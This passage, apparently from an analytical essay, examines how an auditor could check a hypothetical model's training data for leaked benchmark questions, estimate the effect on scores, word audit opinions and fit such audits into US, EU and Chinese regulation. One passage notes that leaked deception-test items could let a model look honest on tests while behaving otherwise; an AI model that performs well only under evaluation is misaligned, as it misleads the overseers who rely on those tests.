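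Two reviewers who know the subject should then judge each doubtful passage independently, following written instructions with worked examples. They should decide whether someone who had read the passage could answer the test question without the skill the question is meant to test. They shouldn't know whether Arbor 2.0 got the question right, since a correct answer would tempt them to see a leak. A third reviewer can settle disagreements, which will probably be common, given how often the two trained coders in Angulo and colleagues' study disagreed about much simpler matters. The auditor should keep a separate count of the passages that remain doubtful.

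### From matches to the score

Suppose 60 of FieldTest's questions have a match. Arbor asserted that no more than 10 did, so its assertion is false, whether or not the leak helped the model. Readers will still want to know how much of the 82% score is genuine.

Arbor 2.0 got 57 of the 60 matched questions right, or 95%. On the other 940 it got 763 right, which is 81.2%. Leaving out the matched questions therefore lowers the score by 0.8 points. The 95% margin of error on the new score is

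1.96 × √(0.812 × 0.188 / 940) ≈ 2.5 points

This margin is how much the score might vary on a different set of 940 questions of the same kind. It is three times the drop, so most buyers would have no reason to change their minds.

Arbor 2.0 and its nearest rival can only be compared fairly on the same questions. Arbor scored 81.2% on the 940 unmatched questions, but the rival's 81% is for all 1,000. If the rival got 54 of the 60 matched questions right, it scored 80.4% on the other 940, and Arbor is still 0.7 points ahead. The auditor therefore needs the rival's results for each question as well as its total.

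The difference between 95% and 81.2% is unlikely to be luck. If all the questions were equally hard, a model that gets 81.2% right would answer at least 57 of 60 correctly only about once in 500 tries. But the matched questions may simply be easier. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard items under controlled conditions and those items spread less widely. Consistent with this, Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

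*Excess Separability* (2026) suggests a correction for a similar comparison. A panel of other models answers every question. Each panel model is either older than the benchmark or trained on data known to be clean. The share of the panel that gets a question right measures how easy it is, so the auditor can compare matched and unmatched questions of equal difficulty. If clean models about as strong as Arbor 2.0 averaged 90% on the 60 matched questions, or 54 correct answers, the leak would account for about three extra correct answers (0.3 points of the total score), rather than the eight it would seem to account for without the correction.

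Clean panels are hard to assemble for established benchmarks. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) looked at 12 models and 11 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, no model was old enough to rule out exposure. Old models also tend to be weak, so they are a poor guide to what a strong model can do easily.

Xiao and Cheng instead compare each question with a reworded version that requires the same skill. A model that has memorised the original wording should do worse on the new one. They tested this on results from models that other researchers had deliberately fine-tuned on test questions. Compared with clean models, the contaminated ones had an average advantage of 18.7 points on the original wording. Models fine-tuned only on the benchmarks' official training questions had no such advantage.

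The comparison with clean models is essential because rewording can change how hard a question is. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short description, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded version. Arbor's auditor could allow for this by rewording 60 unmatched questions along with the 60 matched ones. If Arbor 2.0 lost far more points on the matched questions, memorised wording would be the likely reason. But the method can't detect exposure to reworded copies, because a model that has memorised those copies does no better on the original wording.

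Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on original and reworded questions and found the two rankings almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997 and no model moving more than three places. They conclude that contamination mostly raises all the scores by similar amounts. This is reassuring about leaderboards as a whole, but the models come from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5. A high correlation across 47 models of very different strength is also weak evidence that a one-point lead between two rivals is real. One heavily contaminated model fell 17 places on GSM8K when the questions were reworded, so the ranking can be badly wrong for an individual model.

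### What retraining experiments add

All these comparisons start from a model already trained on the leaked questions. To measure the leak's effect, someone has to train a second model without those questions and keep everything else the same.

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a part of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about long stories, and then tested it on both halves. Accuracy on each rose from 66% to between 85% and 88%, whether the duplicates were exact or reworded. Fine-tuning on similar passages that weren't duplicates made little difference. The effect varied between benchmarks, and on ZebraLogic only exact duplicates raised accuracy.

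A more realistic test mixed four reworded versions of each of 125 MuSR questions into 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher than clean versions of the same models on questions that had no duplicates in the training data. After five passes, Olmo 3 showed no clear gain. Duplicates made up 5% of the examples, which is still a high share.

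If the 60 leaked questions also helped Arbor 2.0 answer the other 940, then its score of 81.2% on those 940 is too high as well, and comparing the two groups understates the effect of the leak. Arbor's auditor could detect this only by testing a model trained without the leak.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a set of competition problems. Scores barely changed with up to 10 copies and rose sharply at around 100. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect. Unlike the gains on MuSR, the gains on MATH vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, probably because these models, with at most 344 million parameters, could solve almost none of the problems without memorising them. The models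 that Spiesberger and colleagues used had at least 7 billion parameters and were already fairly good at the task.

A corpus search can count the copies of each question, so Arbor's auditor should record that number. But the auditor should not treat 10 copies as a safe limit. For the largest of Schaeffer and colleagues' models, 100 copies of the test set made up about 2% of the training text, a far larger share than any accidental leak in Arbor's corpus is likely to reach. On the other hand, larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and Arbor 2.0 is about 300 times larger than their largest model.

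A retraining experiment could also miss the effect of contamination if researchers test the models only before fine-tuning. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiments, the contaminated and clean models could look almost the same before fine-tuning, yet a gap reappeared afterwards.

Repeating all of Arbor 2.0's pretraining would take another 6.25 million chip-hours, which no audit could justify for 60 questions. If the matches were all in the fine-tuning corpus, Arbor could remove them and repeat only that stage, starting from the checkpoint it saved before fine-tuning. If the leak came late in pretraining, Arbor could restart from the last checkpoint before the affected files. If it came earlier, Arbor could train pairs of small models, but their results would be only a rough guide to how a large model would behave. Shihab and colleagues note that restarting from a checkpoint measures only the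 effect of the additional exposure, because the model may have seen the same questions before that checkpoint.

Even a well-designed experiment might not settle Arbor's case, because training results are noisy. The clean version of Olmo 3, which was never trained on the test questions, scored 4 and 6 points lower on the two halves of MuSR after ten passes than after five. Arbor would have to train several versions with the 60 questions and several without them to detect an effect as small as 0.8 points.

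## What the auditor can certify and how to word it

After the search, Arbor's auditor can certify with great confidence how many FieldTest questions had a match, in which files and under which rule, because anyone who ran the same program on the same files would get the same results. The auditor can also certify that Arbor's own decontamination filter ran as described, after checking the code and logs and rerunning the filter on some of the raw data. That statement alone gives buyers little assurance, because a weak filter can run as described and still miss contamination.

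Most buyers want to know whether Arbor 2.0 is free of contamination, but no search can establish that. If the auditor's program found only 60 of the 100 reworded questions planted to test it, it probably missed about 40% of any that were already in the data. It also could not search files that Arbor never declared.

The auditor also cannot certify that the 82% score measures real ability. Arbor 2.0 might have found answers on the web during the test, or Arbor might have released whichever checkpoint scored best, and a corpus search would not detect either. The finding applies only to the version released on 1 September 2026. If Arbor trains the model further in November, the auditor will not have examined the new data.

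### The four forms of opinion

Auditors of financial statements have four ways to state a conclusion. An unqualified opinion means the statements are fair in all material respects. A qualified opinion means they are fair except for a problem the auditor describes. An adverse opinion means they are not fair, and a disclaimer means the auditor gives no opinion. The PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017) contains the US rules for the last three, and *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report* contains the international ones. ISAE 3000 has the same forms for other kinds of claim, so a contamination auditor could adopt them without much change.

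Under ISA 705, the type of modified opinion depends on whether the auditor has found a material error or lacks evidence, and on whether the effects are "pervasive". Effects are pervasive if they extend beyond specific items, affect a substantial proportion of the financial statements, or concern a disclosure that readers need in order to understand the statements as a whole.

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
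|---|---|---|
| The auditor found an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get the evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer |

A qualified opinion only makes sense if much of the assertion holds. If Arbor had made the same assertion about 20 benchmarks and the auditor found too many matches for one of them, the auditor could approve the assertion except for that benchmark. But Arbor's assertion gives one limit for one benchmark, so if the true count is well over the limit, the auditor has nothing left to approve.

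The PCAOB requires auditors to word a qualification with a phrase such as "except for" and bars "subject to" as not clear or forceful enough. A hurried reader could easily mistake "Arbor's claim is accurate, subject to the notes below" for a pass.

### When evidence is missing

If a client's management blocks part of an audit, the auditor first asks management to remove the restriction. If management refuses, ISA 705 requires the auditor to tell the board and look for the evidence elsewhere. If another source is good enough, there is no scope limitation. For example, if Arbor has lost a licensed dataset, the vendor might still have a copy whose hash matches Arbor's records.

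If no other source exists, the auditor has to judge how much the missing evidence could hide. Suppose the search of everything else found matches for four FieldTest questions, and Arbor has lost some short fine-tuning examples, each with room for one question:

- If 5 examples are missing, the total can't exceed nine questions. That is within Arbor's limit of 10, so the auditor doesn't need to modify the opinion.
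- If 40 are missing, the total could be as high as 44. A qualified opinion is reasonable, because the possible damage is material but confined to a small part of the benchmark.
- If 1,000 are missing, they could contain the whole benchmark, and the auditor should disclaim.

In the middle case, the auditor should write "except for any matches in the 40 missing examples", not "except that we could not see 40 examples". The PCAOB requires this distinction because readers need to know what might be wrong with the claim, and they can't learn that from a description of what the auditor was unable to check.

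The reason for the gap also affects which opinion the auditor should give. Under PCAOB standards, an auditor ordinarily has to disclaim an opinion when the client imposes a significant restriction. Under ISA 705, an auditor facing such a restriction qualifies the opinion if the possible effects are material but not pervasive. If they are pervasive, the auditor should withdraw where that is practicable and disclaim where it isn't. Withdrawal would benefit Arbor, since a private company might never have to announce it. A contamination auditor should therefore publish a disclaimer, or at least use the right in the nondisclosure agreement to announce that the audit ended early.

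Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. They cite both standards as precedents, but the standards don't go quite that far. An auditor needs evidence of an error to give an adverse opinion, while a refusal leads to a qualified opinion, a disclaimer or withdrawal. Readers may well suspect that a developer's assertion is false if it withholds data, but an auditor who declared it false on that ground would be guessing.

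A developer could also avoid a scope limitation by making a narrower claim. Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor hired to report only on a company's balance sheet faces no scope limitation if it has full access to the underlying records. Similarly, Arbor could make an assertion about its pretraining corpus alone and receive an unqualified opinion, even if its fine-tuning data was full of test questions. The auditor should refuse such an engagement unless the first sentence of the conclusion names the training stages the audit excludes.

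### Three conclusions for Arbor

In the first case, Arbor gives the auditor full access and the search finds matches for 60 questions:

> We issue an adverse opinion on Arbor's assertion that the training data for the 1 September 2026 version of Arbor 2.0 contained matches for at most 10 of the 1,000 questions in FieldTest 1.1. We found matches for 60, so in our opinion the assertion is materially wrong. The model scored 82.0% on all 1,000 questions and 81.2% on the 940 without a match. We do not know what it would have scored if Arbor had removed the matched questions before training.

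Both standards require the auditor to quantify the error where practicable, so the opinion gives the two counts. It includes the scores because readers might otherwise assume that the leak explains most of Arbor's result. The opinion's last sentence is there because the leaked questions may also have helped the model with the other 940. The opinion does not address intent because the search shows that the questions were in the corpus, but not whether anyone put them there on purpose.

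This opinion holds even if Arbor didn't hand over everything, because undeclared files could only add matches, and 60 are already enough to refute the assertion. An unqualified opinion is harder to support because the auditor also needs evidence that no important files are missing.

In the second case, the auditor finds matches for four questions in the pretraining corpus, but Arbor withholds the fine-tuning data:

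> **Disclaimer of opinion.** We do not express an opinion on Arbor's assertion about FieldTest 1.1. Arbor engaged us to examine the assertion, which covers every stage of training, but did not let us search the 5 million examples it used for fine-tuning. Those examples could contain every FieldTest question, and we had no other way to check them.

The auditor writes "engaged us to examine" because "we examined" would suggest a completed audit. ISA 705 requires a similar change of wording. The auditor also leaves out of the disclaimer how much of the data it did search, because that figure would badly mislead readers even though it is accurate. If the fine-tuning examples average 1,000 tokens, the auditor searched more than 99.9% of Arbor's training tokens.

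The four pretraining matches are missing for a related reason. The PCAOB tells auditors not to list the work they did in a disclaimer, because the list may overshadow the disclaimer. Both standards also forbid a favourable opinion on one part of the accounts alongside a disclaimer on the whole. Arbor could still commission a separate agreed-upon procedures report on the pretraining corpus, which would give the number of matches without an opinion.

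A disclaimer should include unfavorable findings, though, because both standards require auditors to disclose their other reservations. If the auditor learned that Arbor's filter had crashed halfway through, the disclaimer should mention it. If the pretraining corpus had matches for 14 questions rather than four, the assertion would be false whatever the fine-tuning data contained, so the auditor would have to give an adverse opinion instead of a disclaimer.

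In the third case, Arbor appears to cooperate fully, but the token counts don't agree:

> **Disclaimer of opinion.** Arbor engaged us to examine its assertion about FieldTest 1.1. We do not express an opinion on that assertion. Arbor's training logs show that the model processed 15.05 trillion tokens during pretraining. The files that Arbor gave us account for 15 trillion, including repeats. Neither Arbor nor we could identify the other 50 billion tokens, which could include FieldTest questions.

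This wording is based on the PCAOB's sample disclaimer for a company that never counted its inventory and whose records offer no other way to check it. The auditor states the gap in tokens because 0.33% sounds trivial, but 50 billion tokens could hold 250,000 copies of FieldTest. The auditor doesn't accuse Arbor of hiding anything, since a logging fault or a miscounted repeat could explain the gap. If Arbor later finds the cause, the auditor can check it and issue a new opinion.

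Token counts are a problem even for an unqualified opinion, because thousands of copies of the benchmark could fit within the tolerance for reconciling the records. An honest favourable opinion would state this tolerance and say that the auditor relied on Arbor's assurance for anything smaller. An auditor unwilling to do that should limit the opinion to the files Arbor supplied.

### What the report contains and who sees it

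Brundage and colleagues list six parts of an audit report: scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning, recommendations and documentation. In Arbor's report, the scope would list the model, the benchmark version, the training stages, and anything the auditor left out and why. The reasoning would cover the match rule, the search's recall on planted questions and how the auditor treated doubtful passages. Another auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the key steps. The auditor might recommend running a stricter filter on data from outside vendors.

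They also offer sample conclusions with the limits written into the sentence. One, for their lowest assurance level, covers only what the auditors found in a three-week evaluation through the API that ordinary customers use. Another, for a much deeper audit, rules out undisclosed training runs only above an agreed size. For each level, they describe what the audit can't detect. Arbor's report should do the same on its first page, starting with reworded copies that are too different to meet the match rule.

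Under the proposal, the company's board, the relevant executives and sometimes regulators get the full report. Other employees and government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version, and the public gets a standard summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. The company can publish its own summary if the auditor attests that it is fair. Arbitrators settle disputes over redactions until a standards body exists to do so.

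Arbor could reasonably redact vendor names, source proportions, file paths and the matched passages. It shouldn't be able to redact the form of the opinion, the counts, the match rule, the measured recall or the description of missing data. The auditor also has to explain any scope limitation in its own report. The PCAOB doesn't let financial auditors leave that explanation to a note in the client's accounts, and a line in Arbor's system card wouldn't be enough either.

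The rule that the board sees everything should have an exception for hidden test questions. If the auditor searched for unpublished questions, a complete report would reveal them to the developer. The auditor should put them in a sealed annex that only a second auditor can open.

### When the opinion stops applying

An audit of a company's safety practices can be out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certification to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse or drop to a lower status when any of those conditions changes. They admit that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new review.

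An opinion on contamination should stop being valid when Arbor trains the model further, even if the product keeps its name. The count of matches in the audited files remains correct, but it no longer describes the model that customers use. The opinion would stay valid after a change to the price or the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), because neither changes the training data.

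Renewing the opinion could take little work. After further training, the auditor needs to search only the new data and add any newly matched questions to the old total. If the first search matched four questions, the new data could match up to six others and Arbor would still be within its limit. The opinion also needs renewal before it can apply to scores on a new version of the benchmark. If FieldTest 1.2 replaced 50 questions, the auditor would have to search the whole corpus, but only for the 50 new ones.

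The opinion should include a hash of the model's weights, so that Arbor can't attach the opinion to a successor. Customers who use the model over the internet can't check this hash, and Arbor would have to tell the auditor about every update. If the auditor later discovers undeclared training files or a bug in the search program, the opinion was unsound from the start. The auditor should withdraw it publicly and explain why, instead of letting it expire.

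### The Fairly Trained certificate

The nonprofit Fairly Trained already certifies training data, although for copyright and not contamination. Its *Licensed Model Certification* requires all of a model's training data to be licensed for the purpose, openly licensed, in the public domain or owned by the developer. The same rule applies to the training data of any other model that the developer builds on or uses to make synthetic data. The developer must also have robust processes for checking rights and for recording which data went into each training run.

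Fairly Trained bases its certificate on a written submission, in which the developer answers questions about its data and internal processes. It may ask for more information, and it reviews the certificate every year. Even the largest companies pay at most $6,500 in the first year, about 2% of the lowest estimate for a basic audit of an AI company.

In Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, an interview from soon after Fairly Trained's launch, Newton-Rex said that "a lot of this is trust-based right now" and that the organisation does not go into companies' systems. So Fairly Trained trusts that the submission is accurate and that no other data went into the model. It also expects companies to report any later change that would make them lose the certificate, but it can withdraw a certificate itself if new information emerges.

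Newton-Rex considered this adequate because companies that train without licences are fairly open about it. That was a reasonable argument for copyright, where many developers defend the practice as legal. It doesn't apply to benchmarks, since no developer would openly defend training on them. Contamination is also often accidental, so an honest developer may not report it because it hasn't noticed it.

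Few companies have obtained the certificate. A Fairly Trained list of certified companies and models has 13 entries, mostly small music and audio companies, and includes no leading AI developer. The scheme shows that some companies will pay for a public statement about their training data, but it doesn't show that large developers would let anyone inspect theirs.

The name "Fairly Trained" also implies more than the certificate's criteria cover. At its launch, Fairly Trained described the certificate as a badge to help consumers and companies choose models. The certificate requires consent, which can come from a record label or picture library. A musician whose label licensed a song without asking might not call the result fair. Fairly Trained acknowledges that creators disagree about this and doesn't claim that the certificate settles the debate, but customers who see only the badge won't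 learn about the disagreement.

### Reading too much into a certificate

The same could happen to Arbor's report. The auditor might write that a search of certain files found matches for four questions, and Arbor might reduce this to "independently audited" in its advertisements. Customers could then conclude that all of Arbor's scores are sound, or even that the model is safe.

Research on financial audits suggests that this worry is justified. *The audit expectation gap* (Quick, 2020) reviews decades of studies of the difference between what auditors do and what the public expects of them. In a US survey by Epstein and Geiger, 47% of investors wanted absolute assurance that accounts contained no material errors, and 71% wanted it for fraud, although no audit offers absolute assurance. Bedard and colleagues found that many investors, including professionals, wrongly believed that auditors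 had checked information outside the financial statements.

Clear wording helps, but it may not be enough. In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) compared 110 experienced auditors with 117 MBA students, who stood in for non-professional investors. Everyone read a company's report on its water use and an auditor's report that gave either limited or reasonable assurance. The limited-assurance report stated plainly that the work was much narrower and that the auditor gave no opinion. Participants had to answer questions about these points correctly before continuing.

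The students were less confident in the information when the assurance was limited, but they still trusted it more than the auditors did (p = 0.040, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the groups agreed). With reasonable assurance, there was no significant gap. The evidence that the gap depends on the level of assurance is suggestive but not conclusive, because it only just passed the usual threshold, on a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass. The accounting firm KPMG, which sells both kinds of assurance, helped fund the research.

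Auditors could respond by offering only reasonable assurance, but that would cost more and may not be achievable for contamination while they can't rule out a small hidden file. They could also explain more in the report, but the studies in Quick's review give mixed results. Innes, Brown and Hatherly found that longer reports narrowed the gap overall, while their earlier study found that longer reports also raised readers' expectations about matters the reports didn't cover. Teaching people about auditing seems to work better, although Quick doubts that anyone could teach millions of investors. Contamination reports would have fewer readers, and many of them would be engineers who already know what a benchmark is.

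Even an audit that readers misunderstand could leave buyers better informed, because readers already read too much into developers' own claims. "We decontaminated our training data" sounds reassuring but commits the developer to almost nothing. Whether an audit helps depends on what it covers. A favourable opinion on the pretraining corpus alone could leave buyers worse off if it stopped them asking about fine-tuning.

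The contract can prevent some of this by forbidding badges and requiring Arbor's developer to quote the conclusion in full whenever it mentions the audit. Before publication, the auditor could also show the draft conclusion to a few dozen likely buyers and ask them whether they think the next version of Arbor will be clean too and whether the auditor checked any other benchmark. If many answer yes, the auditor should rewrite the conclusion.

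## Why no regime of such audits exists, and who could create one

Arbor could commission a contamination audit now, because the search tools and forms of audit opinion already exist. But as of December 2026, no standing programme has outsiders search a leading developer's training data for test questions. The best evidence on current practice is a January 2026 review by Brundage and colleagues of outside assessments of the leading developers. They put the most thorough assessments at AAL-1, the lowest of their assurance levels, at which auditors get no training data. They thought AAL-2, at which auditors get some, could be ready by mid-2026 if developers invested in standard methods and in protecting their secrets.

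That review is almost a year old, and developers keep many of their contracts with evaluators confidential, so a developer may have let someone search its training data without telling the public. A secret search would not help a buyer decide whether to believe a benchmark score.

### The White House accord

The most prominent American commitment to outside audits is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls:

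1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the third layer, under which each company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". As these two reports describe them, none of the four layers concerns training data, benchmark scores or decontamination.

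A determined auditor could still use the accord to ask about training data. Companies monitor capabilities and alignment partly with tests, and a test that has leaked into the training data gives a misleading result. If questions about deceptive behaviour got into the fine-tuning data along with ideal answers, the model might look honest on the test but not be honest elsewhere. The auditor could reasonably ask whether anyone had searched the data for those questions, but the company could refuse to say.

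On 3 December, the six companies agreed on dates. According to Stan, they will hire their auditors, form their internal teams and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then. The auditors could start work a month before they have the standards they are supposed to check, and they have no deadline for finishing. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the White House as saying that the auditors' job is "to monitor model safety". Most people would not take that to include checking for a leaked maths benchmark.

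Nobody can enforce these commitments. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump praised the companies' "self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did leave open the possibility that the measures might one day become law.

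Desai instead objects that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from the minimum qualifications Desai recommends, but the criticism is sound. Under the quoted wording, Arbor could hire the firm that designed its decontamination filter and call that firm independent.

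An executive order of 2 June 2026 also set up a voluntary US government review of new models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The government has kept the framework for these reviews confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump to publish it. Until that happens, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers are allowed to examine training data.

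Congress could require more. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections. A corpus audit needs all three, so the bill would be a natural place to provide for one. But Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal AI legislation and that Congress is at an impasse, so the bill's prospects look poor.

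### What the European Commission can demand

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use its powers over general-purpose AI models. Under *Article 91* of the EU's AI Act, it may ask a developer for the documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The documentation must describe where the training data came from and how the developer cleaned and filtered it. The Commission could therefore ask Arbor which benchmarks it had searched for, in which files and under what match rule, and could fine Arbor if the answer was incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

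The threat of a fine would be valuable in a contamination audit because an invited auditor has little protection against a developer that leaves a dataset off its file list. The threat would make the omission riskier for the developer, though it wouldn't help the Commission find the missing dataset.

*Article 92* lets the European Commission evaluate the model itself if the written answers are not enough, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The provision does not mention training data.

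The European Commission set out more detailed rules in July, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). They entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation lists the kinds of access the Commission may request, including access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. The training corpus isn't on the list, but the list is open-ended. Access may extend to everything the developer's own employees can see, and must cover every element of the model that the evaluation needs.

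The Commission's lawyers could argue that the Commission may read the corpus because some of Arbor's employees can. Arbor's lawyers would reply that the power covers access to a model, and that a model does not include the text used to train it. Both readings are plausible, and the regulation is too new for the courts to have settled the question.

The Act's purpose may be a bigger obstacle. It has rules on safety, copyright and documentation, but it isn't meant to guarantee the benchmark scores in a product announcement. Safety tests are an exception, because developers must properly evaluate models with systemic risk, and the EU's voluntary code of practice lists keeping test data out of training among the signs of a valid evaluation. The Commission would therefore have a fairly good reason to search training data for a leaked test of biological knowledge, but a much weaker reason to search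 it for FieldTest.

In other respects, the Commission's procedure suits a contamination audit well. The Commission, not the developer, chooses the experts. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This rule is much more specific than anything in the White House accord. The Commission can also order a developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which would help keep hidden test questions secret.

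Buyers may not learn what the experts find, because the experts must protect business secrets and the evaluation exists to help the Commission enforce the law. The Commission could find that 60 questions had leaked, decide that Arbor had broken no rule and close the matter without telling anyone who relies on the score.

### California, New York and China

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report, with each new model, on their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The Act also protects whistleblowers and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It does not require any developer to hire an auditor or give outsiders access to its training data. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from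 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and it could sponsor audits, since financial regulators are used to relying on auditors' work. But the Act concerns severe harm and does not give outsiders a right to search training data. Illinois has gone further and ordered audits of AI developers. California and the EU both require public summaries of training data, but these are too general to show whether a particular question is in a corpus.

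China regulates training data directly. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, officials inspecting a service can require the provider to explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, and to give them technical and data support. A standard for security assessments also sets out how to sample the corpus. People must read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% of these must be acceptable. Software must check at least 10% of the corpus, with a pass rate of at least 98%. The provider can do the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor.

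These checks screen for illegal and politically unacceptable content, not test questions. The human sample would also be nearly useless for finding contamination. If 1,000 of Arbor's 10 billion documents contained a FieldTest question, a random sample of 4,000 documents would have about a 1 in 2,500 chance of including one. A 98% pass rate would be far too lenient, because Arbor could pass with 200 million contaminated documents.

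The software check is more promising. If only 11 documents contain a FieldTest question, a program that reads a random 10% of the corpus has about a 69% chance of reading at least one of them. The check already needs a program that searches a billion documents for forbidden words, so adding FieldTest's 20-grams to the list would be a small change. China's rules therefore show that a government can make developers examine their training data by a set method, though the public might not learn the result, since these assessments are for the regulator.

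### Why developers might refuse

A developer has at least five reasons to say no, and they are not equally good.

The most obvious objection is probably trade secrets. A rival that knew Arbor's sources and their proportions could avoid a lot of expensive experiments. But the audit only has to publish a count of matched questions, and the auditor can work in an enclave or on Arbor's premises. Companies already take a similar risk with financial auditors and with the security testers they hire to break into their systems. Trump raised a related objection when, according to Duball, he told reporters that it is very hard for somebody to "get into these models" because they are so complex. That may be true of a model's inner workings, but searching a text file for a known sentence is not complex.

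Copyright is a harder problem. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A developer with similar files has good reason to keep outsiders away from its corpus. The check for missing data is riskier for the developer than the search for test questions. A program that looks only for FieldTest's 20-grams won't report which novels it scanned, but an auditor checking for missing data needs a complete list of files with their sources, which is roughly what the New York Times asked OpenAI for when it sued. If the auditor keeps that list in its records, a court could order the auditor to produce it.

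The auditor could leave the list with Arbor and keep only its hash. This would reduce the risk, but the publishers could still demand the list from Arbor. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for auditors who act in good faith, but these would not protect the developer. Lawmakers could go further and bar plaintiffs from using audit records as evidence. Authors and publishers would strongly oppose this, with some justification, because a developer could use an audit to hide evidence. There is no complete answer to that objection when the developer has serious copyright problems.

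The privacy objection is easier to meet. Arbor's fine-tuning corpus may include conversations that users never agreed to let an auditor read. Software can search these conversations, so reviewers need to read only the passages that seem to match. A leaked exam question is rarely private, but the rest of the conversation may be, so Arbor could remove names from each passage before a reviewer sees it.

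Every additional person with access is also a security risk. Somebody could bribe an auditor, steal a laptop or exploit a badly configured account. But an auditor searching the corpus needs neither a copy of the data nor the model's weights, which are usually what a thief would want most. Arbor's own contractors may well be a greater risk, since many of them handle training data every day. The security risk is a good reason to arrange the audit carefully, but not to refuse it.

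The remaining issue is cost. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that safety audits would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the two highest levels. A contamination audit has a much narrower subject but needs deeper access to the data, so it could cost more or less.

Arbor 2.0's pretraining cost about $12.5 million, based on Arbor's own numbers and a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The lowest estimate for an audit is 2.4% of that, and a $1 million audit would be 8%. Indexing the whole pretraining corpus for an exact search would cost about $16,000, assuming a generous $10 an hour for the machine. Embedding the corpus to look for reworded questions would cost about $178,000. Most of the rest of an audit's budget would pay for people to negotiate access, reconcile records and judge doubtful passages.

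A leading developer could easily afford such an audit, but a start-up might not be able to. Desai warns that if assurance is too expensive for smaller firms, it will leave gaps in the market. A sensible answer would be a cheap set of agreed-upon procedures for small developers, perhaps covering only the fine-tuning corpus and two or three benchmarks.

The decisive reason may be a sixth, that developers have little incentive to be audited. A developer that refuses an audit loses nothing, since its customers have never seen an audited score and don't expect one. A developer that volunteers has to pay for the audit and may have to publish an adverse opinion, while its rivals make the same claim without one. Brundage and colleagues describe the same problem for safety, where careful companies bear costs that careless ones avoid. They argue that audits can reward careful developers by making quality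 visible, but this works only if buyers look for the audit, so someone has to make the first few audits worthwhile for developers.

### Would new tests make audits unnecessary?

A sceptic could accept everything so far and still think the audit is a waste of money. A benchmark is meant to measure ability. If FieldTest may have leaked, its designers can write new questions and keep them private, and then nobody needs to see Arbor's corpus.

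This is a powerful objection. If experts charge $300 to write and check a question, the lowest estimated cost of an audit would pay for 1,000 new ones, enough to replace FieldTest entirely. The new test would work for every model on the market, whereas an audit covers one version of one model, and Arbor could defeat it by hiding a file. The new test would also measure a model's ability directly, while an auditor who finds 60 leaked questions still has to estimate how much they helped.

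Evaluators running private tests once had to send their questions to the developer's own servers, which exposed the questions. The enclave pilots with Google's Gemini showed a way to avoid this. If that method becomes routine, evaluators could reuse hidden questions many times without exposing them.

For somebody choosing a model next month, a good private test is usually the better purchase. But there are several things it can't do.

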